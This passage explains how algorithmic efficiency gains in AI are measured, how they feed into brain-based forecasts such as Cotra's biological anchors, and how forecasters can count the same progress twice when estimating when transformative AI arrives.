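The measured rate of progress depends just as much on the design used as the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. So forecasters can't use a rate measured from an old design to predict how fast today's designs will improve.

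Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use many tests at once. They give each of 179 models a capability number and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty number, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. They then write:

> capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

A higher b means better algorithms. k is estimated by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training method. The average k is 0.168, and b rises by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

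The estimates are very uncertain. They come from only three usable model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and range from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction a year. The central estimate is 20-fold for the newest family and 4- and 5-fold for the other two. The method also assumes that the rate is the same at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes.

### Running language models

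The functional method depends on how much computation it takes to run a model, so none of these rates belongs in it. Gundlach and colleagues measured something closer, the price of running a model. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark, including the extra text that reasoning models write before they answer. For the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science and mathematics.

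Part of that fall in prices comes from shrinking profit margins and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at models that any company can download and offer, since competition should keep those prices near cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold per year, which they credit to better algorithms.

| Source | Cost measured | Fall per year | Halving time |
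| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Training compute, extrapolated along the trend among notable models | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running, algorithmic part | 3-fold | 8 months |

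The last row still measures price, which software can lower without removing any multiplications, by keeping a chip busier or using less precise numbers. The rate of decline also varies with the difficulty of the test, so a single rate for "AI" would hide most of the variation. Before any adjustment for hardware, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science test and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

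For a brain estimate that starts from an image network, the running cost of image networks is the better guide, and it has fallen more slowly in recent years. The choice makes a large difference over six years. The table starts from an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s made with a 2020 network:

| Assumed halving time | Based on | Fall in six years | Estimate in 2026 (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.6 months | Price of running language models | 730-fold | 1.4 × 10¹² |
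| 15 months | Early vision comparison, 2012–2017 | 28-fold | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| 27 months | AlexNet's score, 2017–2021 | 6-fold | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 42 months | Higher vision score, 2019–2024 | 3-fold | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The bottom two rows fit recent vision results best. To justify the top row, a forecaster would need a reason to think that image recognition has as much inefficiency left to remove as language models did in 2024.

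### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known forecast to combine a brain estimate with algorithmic progress. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, the framework treats computation as the main bottleneck and splits the forecast into two questions: how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone will be able to afford it.

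Cotra answers the first question with several biological "anchors". One multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by the time a person takes to grow up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Others use the brain's FLOP/s to choose the size of a network and then estimate how much training it needs. The most demanding anchor adds up the computation of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, and gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

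The second answer depends on hardware prices, how much companies will spend, and algorithmic progress. For algorithmic progress, she started with Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months but lengthened it to two or three years. She reasoned that researchers work directly on reducing the compute that ImageNet networks need, and probably do less of this for something as large as transformative AI. She also limited the total reduction, so the evolution anchor could fall from 10⁴¹ to about 10³⁶ FLOP but no further. That would take 33 years at one halving every two years. The limit is a judgement, since nobody has proven a floor.

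Leaving the limit aside, the calculation for a later year is:

> requirement = 2020 requirement × 2^(−years since 2020 ÷ halving time)

The forecast date is the year in which someone can afford that much computation.

### How progress gets counted twice

The formula works only if the starting figure describes the software of 2020. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post about a forecasting tournament, defines the requirement in terms of designs available in 2020 and treats the forecast of algorithmic efficiency as a separate input.

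Suppose a forecaster starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from a 2020 network and assumes a halving time of 15 months. The 72 months to 2026 contain 4.8 halvings, which divide the estimate by 2^4.8, or about 28. The estimate for 2026 is therefore 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

A second forecaster repeats the brain calculation with a 2026 network. If progress went as assumed, the result is also 3.6 × 10¹³, which already reflects the six years of progress. If this forecaster puts the figure into a model that starts in 2020, the model divides by 28 again for the same six years and gives 1.3 × 10¹².

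| | Estimate for 2026 (FLOP/s) | Estimate for 2030 (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 network, progress counted from 2020 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 3.9 × 10¹² |
| 2026 network, progress counted from 2026 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 3.9 × 10¹² |
| 2026 network, progress counted from 2020 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

The effect of an error in the brain estimate on a forecast date depends on how the model uses the estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. With the 15-month halving time, the combined gain is about 7-fold a year. If training compute is proportional to the brain's FLOP/s, as in the anchor based on growing up, a 28-fold error moves the date forward by 1.7 years.

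The error is larger if the brain's FLOP/s sets the size of the network. Training compute grows with the number of weights times the amount of data, and developers currently increase the two in proportion. A network 28 times smaller would therefore need about 780 times less computation to train, and the date would be 3.4 years earlier.

Forecasters can also make the same mistake in less obvious ways. The gaming-card estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes a program after several years of improvement, so a forecaster who applies those years again counts them twice. Progress is also counted twice if a forecast lowers the requirement to reflect better algorithms while using "effective compute", a measure that already multiplies the computation people actually use by the gains from those algorithms.

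An estimate from counting neurons and synapses isn't tied to the software of any particular year. Before a forecaster can apply algorithmic progress to it, someone has to tie it to a year by judging how much more or less computation that year's software would need than the brain does.

### What happened to the forecast, and what replaced it

Cotra's central estimate for transformative AI was around the 2050s. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) calls that date no longer plausible and says most current views range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the premises of Cotra's report as impressively correct but its conclusion as about twenty years too late, and attributes much of the error to algorithmic progress. Efficiency had grown by about 200% a year, compared with the 30% Cotra assumed.

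Over six years, progress of 30% a year compounds to about 5-fold and 200% to about 730-fold, a difference of about 150-fold. That is larger than the range disputed in many arguments about the brain itself. The verdict of "twenty years" is based on comparing one forecast with newer ones, since transformative AI hasn't arrived. If much of the 200% came from using better designs in ever larger training runs, that rate may not continue when the growth in training runs slows.

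Some newer forecasts don't use a brain estimate. Ho, Denain and their co-workers extend the trend in their capability scores, which have risen by about 0.55 a year for the leading models. By simple extrapolation, models in October 2028 would be able to do tasks that take people about 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This avoids guessing what share of the brain a task represents, but it assumes that the trend will continue, and they note that slower growth in computing could break it.

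The trend's yearly 0.55 includes about 0.3 that better algorithms would add if training compute stayed the same. A forecaster who extends the full trend and then adds 0.3 a year for better algorithms would count that progress twice.
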